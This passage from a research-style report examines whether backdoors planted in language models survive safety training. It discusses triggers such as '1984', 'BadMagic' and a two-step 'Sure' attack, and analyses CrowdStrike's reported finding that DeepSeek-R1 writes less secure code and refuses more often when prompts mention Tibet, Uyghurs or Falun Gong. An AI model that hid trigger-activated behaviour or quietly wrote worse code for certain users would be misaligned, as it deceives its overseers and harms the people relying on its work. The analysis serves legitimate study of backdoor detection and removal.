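None of the four newer experiments applied safety training after planting the backdoor. Betley and colleagues state that they tested neither mitigations nor defences. Tan and colleagues write that their backdoor persists under standard fine-tuning, but they report no experiment in which they trained the backdoored model further.

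Kong and colleagues came nearest to such a test by making 10% of the fine-tuning data refusals of harmful requests. Their backdoor still worked 75% to 83% of the time. The refusals did change one of the older attacks, which used openly harmful examples and the trigger "BadMagic". They cut the poisoned Llama model's compliance with harmful requests from 70% to 5% when the trigger was absent, but it still complied with 62% when the trigger was present, so the misbehaviour was mostly confined to the trigger. Because the model learned from the refusals and the backdoor examples at the same time, these results are weak evidence about safety training that comes later. In the insecure-code experiments, training on good examples afterwards worked far better than mixing them in.

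A developer who wanted to put an inductive trigger into safety data would first have to guess it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) recovers triggers from poisoned training examples that backdoored models leak. The Terminator model was trained only on benevolent examples, so it has no poisoned ones to leak. Betley and colleagues expect that inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, would help. But it requires the developer to know in advance which generalisation to prevent, which they expect to be difficult.

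Safety data may still contain the trigger by accident, because 1984 is a common date and the title of a famous novel. However, a question about George Orwell's novel mentions 1984 without telling the model that it is the current year. The model probably already answers such questions normally, so training on them would correct very little.

The presidents' strings look much rarer, but safety training might correct the model's response to them more often. If every string has eight digits and two of them give the president's number, nearly half of all random eight-digit numbers match a president. Order and account numbers in ordinary requests would then count as triggers, and every normal reply to them would train against the presidential behaviour. This assumes that the model responds to such numbers within an ordinary request, which the researchers did not report testing.

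The Terminator backdoor could also weaken even if safety training never mentions 1984. It depends on knowledge of the films, which safety training would hardly affect, and on a readiness to play the character, which came from a short fine-tuning run. Removing that readiness would be enough. Training on HHH answers would have a lot to correct if the model talks like the Terminator on everyday prompts, but almost nothing if it sounds like a normal assistant until someone mentions the year. More training on kind answers in character might even strengthen the backdoor, since such answers created it. The Hitler persona is probably better protected, because the benign examples had already taught the model to behave normally without the format.

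Some of these implants may disappear even without safety training. When Clarke and colleagues retrained all of Gemma's weights on the number lists instead of using LoRA, most models learned to answer Michael in German and then stopped doing so in later passes through the same data.

The "Sure" backdoor is the clearest target for safety training because breaking either of its two steps would stop it. Training against the first step requires the trigger word. Training could break the second step without the trigger, using examples in which a reply starts to agree to a harmful request and then refuses. Tan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's earlier safety training may be why GPT-3.5-turbo stopped after "Sure". If so, safety training done before a backdoor is planted can keep it from working by removing the tendency it relies on.

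## DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive topics: a trigger nobody is known to have planted

Researchers trained almost all the models described so far themselves, so they knew what had gone into them. In November 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike reported something like a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model wrote vulnerable code more often when its instructions mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. The effect is far weaker than that of a typical planted backdoor, one attempt to reproduce it failed, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows the cause.

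### What CrowdStrike measured

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test with 50 coding tasks from ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. To the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", CrowdStrike added phrases about who would use the code. Some phrases named a kind of organisation ("for a cybersecurity company"), and others a place or group ("based in Taiwan", "run by Uyghurs"). The researchers ran every task five times in each of 121 configurations, for a total of 30,250 prompts. They used the full 671-billion-parameter model directly, without the filters that DeepSeek's own app might add. Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

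With no added phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, the highest in CrowdStrike's report. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. The headline claim that the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities rises "by up to 50%" also refers to a relative increase.

CrowdStrike adds that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) led to significantly less secure code, but it gives no separate rate for any of the three. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that the company picked its most striking results, and assumes that the missing figures were less bad. CrowdStrike also gives no rate for an industrial control system outside Tibet, so the industrial setting may account for part of the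 rise.

Chance may also explain some of the increase, since a few of the 121 configurations will score high by luck. Each configuration had 250 prompts, so 27.2% would be 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than at the baseline. If the true rate were 19% in every configuration, the highest observed rate would typically be about 25%, and if it were 21%, about 28%. These estimates assume that the answers are independent, but the configurations reuse the same tasks, which should narrow the spread somewhat. Even so, the Tibet figure alone is weak evidence, and the broader claim rests on significance tests that CrowdStrike mentions but does not show.

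The scoring adds more uncertainty. A human annotator checked 85 of the answers, and the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Errors that are equally common with and without a trigger would shrink the measured difference. But 85 answers are too few to show whether the scoring model is more likely to label code vulnerable when the code mentions Tibet.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. R1 often planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then answered with a one-line refusal. There was no outside filter, so this behaviour must come from the weights. The refusals also make the vulnerability rates harder to interpret, because the tasks R1 agreed to do may not be typical of all fifty.

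CrowdStrike had released some results two months earlier. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reports that about 23% of standard responses contained insecure or faulty code, compared with more than 42% when the project was linked to the terrorist group Islamic State. DeepSeek refused 61% of the Islamic State requests. Any explanation based on Chinese politics has to account for the fact that the largest published effect involved a group that governments far beyond China oppose.

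CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits when companies worry about AI coding tools, so outside checks are especially valuable here.

### Attempts to reproduce the result

The most direct check is *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz about work with a collaborator. They compared two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers with a control phrase on 20 tasks, five times each. They saw no noticeable difference in the code's vulnerability, whether they used a five-point score or yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. They also found no difference on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that checks code with an analysis program instead of a language model.

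These tests could easily have missed an effect of the reported size. A rise from 19% to 27.2% would be statistically significant only about 28% of the time with 100 answers per condition, and about 64% of the time with 282. In the first test, the judge also rated about 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. A commenter who read the answers agreed that the code was insecure. The gap between 85% and CrowdStrike's 19% suggests that the two teams used very different tasks or standards. As gersonkroiz points out, CrowdStrike left out many details of its design, and neither replicator had a background in security.

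Tests of later DeepSeek models don't settle the matter either. In May 2026 the US government contractor Booz Allen tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, three other Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using the same opening prompt as CrowdStrike. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that when the prompt said the code was for a US government agency, the vulnerability score rose by 5% for V4-Pro and 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, and fell by 18% for Claude. But the trigger here is an American customer, not a topic that Beijing suppresses. CrowdStrike had found the opposite pattern in R1, which wrote its most secure code for the United States, according to TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*.

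Booz Allen's 27 triggers included Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but the company publishes no vulnerability rates for those three. Because of refusals, it could score only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs, an average of fewer than eight per combination of model and trigger. Booz Allen says it has no proof of intentional flaws. It recommends banning Chinese models from government use and, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, sells AI evaluation services.

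Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, tested the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 evaluations on topics such as shutdown and human oversight, but does not mention any that tested code security under political prompts.

### Why the case matters

If the effect is real, the trigger is a topic unrelated to the task. A Tibetan bank would include the trigger in its prompt just by describing itself, with no attacker involved. DeepSeek-R1 had also been through its developer's full post-training, whereas most experiments on backdoor removal use a few thousand safety-training examples chosen by researchers.

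But the effect is small. In the two-parameter model used earlier, a rise from 19% to 27.2% corresponds to a trigger weight *v* of about 0.5, compared with 12 for the planted backdoor in the first example. The trigger in the sleeper agent code model also had a much larger effect. R1 writes vulnerable code about one time in five without any trigger, so it doesn't meet a strict definition of a backdoor, which requires the behaviour to be hidden when the trigger is absent.

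Triggers that nobody planted have turned up in other models. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) searched for them in normally trained code models and found them common across many tasks. In one case, changing the name "id" in a piece of code to "jupyter_eid" made the model describe the function as opening a project, when it closed an item. The fragments that make up these triggers also occur in real code. An algorithm had to search for these literal triggers, whereas a person could guess the topics CrowdStrike used. Because triggers can arise in normal training, finding one in a released model is not in itself evidence of sabotage.

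### Sabotage, side effect or distraction

Someone could have trained R1 to write flawed code for groups that Beijing dislikes. CrowdStrike considers this unlikely, and the published examples don't fit it well. When asked for code to handle PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 hard-coded secret values and read user data insecurely, but the code was not valid PHP. A saboteur would want the program to run, since the victim would fix or discard one that didn't. A saboteur would also gain little from eight more vulnerable programs per hundred, although such a small effect would be easier to hide.

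CrowdStrike suggests that the behavior may be a side effect of training for political compliance. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to meet them. NIST, the US standards agency, found in tests that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American reference models. Such training could have taught R1 to associate words like "Falun Gong" with something bad, and that association could then have affected the code it writes, as in emergent misalignment.

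However, emergent misalignment usually starts from training on bad answers, whereas R1's political training presumably consists of refusals and approved statements. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues that training models against their own beliefs can induce misalignment. That might apply if R1 learned what happened at Tiananmen Square in pretraining and was later trained to avoid or contradict it. A simpler possibility is that training R1 to refuse certain groups also made it help them less well when it does not refuse, which would also explain its worse help for Islamic State.

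If either version is right, the trigger was probably common in post-training, since political training would often mention Falun Gong and Uyghurs. But there would have been almost no behaviour overlap, because the right answers in that training were refusals or political statements, never secure code. Training of that kind would not have corrected the insecure code, and on this account it caused it.

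The remaining possibility is that unusual context lowers code quality in general. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models wrote more vulnerable code as prompts became less clear, complete and consistent, but "based in Tibet" is clear. In a closer comparison, *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant descriptions of the user's nationality, gender and experience to programming problems and collected more than 35,000 programs. On average, correctness fell by 1.54 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it improved with every description in GPT-OSS-120B. Security showed no systematic pattern. Irrelevant context can therefore change code quality, but these results give little reason to expect it to make code consistently less secure. The replicators also found that R1 seemed to solve ordinary programming problems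 normally under politically hostile prompts, which counts against a general loss of quality.

TechSpot describes a possible explanation that CrowdStrike raised in September, that R1 learned from poorer code written in some regions. If so, pretraining would have created the association without any political purpose.

### What would tell the causes apart

DeepSeek's training records could settle the question, but outsiders don't have them. They can still run tests on which the explanations disagree.

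| Test | Deliberate planting | Side effect of political training | General loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's base model, before post-training | Depends on when it happened | No effect | Effect |
| Unusual but politically neutral places | No effect | No effect | Effect |
| Western models given the Tibet prompt | No effect | No effect | Effect |
| Ordinary tasks with no bearing on security | Normal work | Probably worse work | Worse work |

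CrowdStrike's list of places and groups has no good neutral control. Every entry except the United States is sensitive in China or, in the case of Islamic State, nearly everywhere. A prompt about Bolivia or Iceland would be a better control. CrowdStrike also tested several Western models but published only their baseline rates, so readers cannot see whether those models also wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet.

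CrowdStrike also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and this model often showed stronger biases than R1. Testing the original Llama model, before that training, on the same prompts would show whether the bias came from R1's answers. If it did, the cause is something R1 learned, and a weakness shared by all models is a much less likely explanation.

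*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature in a DeepSeek-R1 model that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government, and tested how it affects answers to 30 politically sensitive questions. Researchers could also test CrowdStrike's explanation by suppressing this feature while the model writes code for a Tibetan client. If political training is to blame, the code should become more secure. The side-effect explanation also predicts that, if the pattern in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* holds here, R1's code should be least secure on the topics closest to its political training. Its refusal rate on each topic could serve as a rough measure of that closeness.

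The most important comparison for judging whether the association survived post-training is with R1's base model, which DeepSeek has published. Since a base model only continues text, researchers would need to test it with code files that name the client in a comment. If the effect appears only after post-training, the association never had to survive that stage, and the case is not evidence about whether backdoors do. Even if the base model already shows the effect, researchers would need to measure its strength before and after post-training, because a remaining gap of eight points could be most of the original effect or a small part of it.
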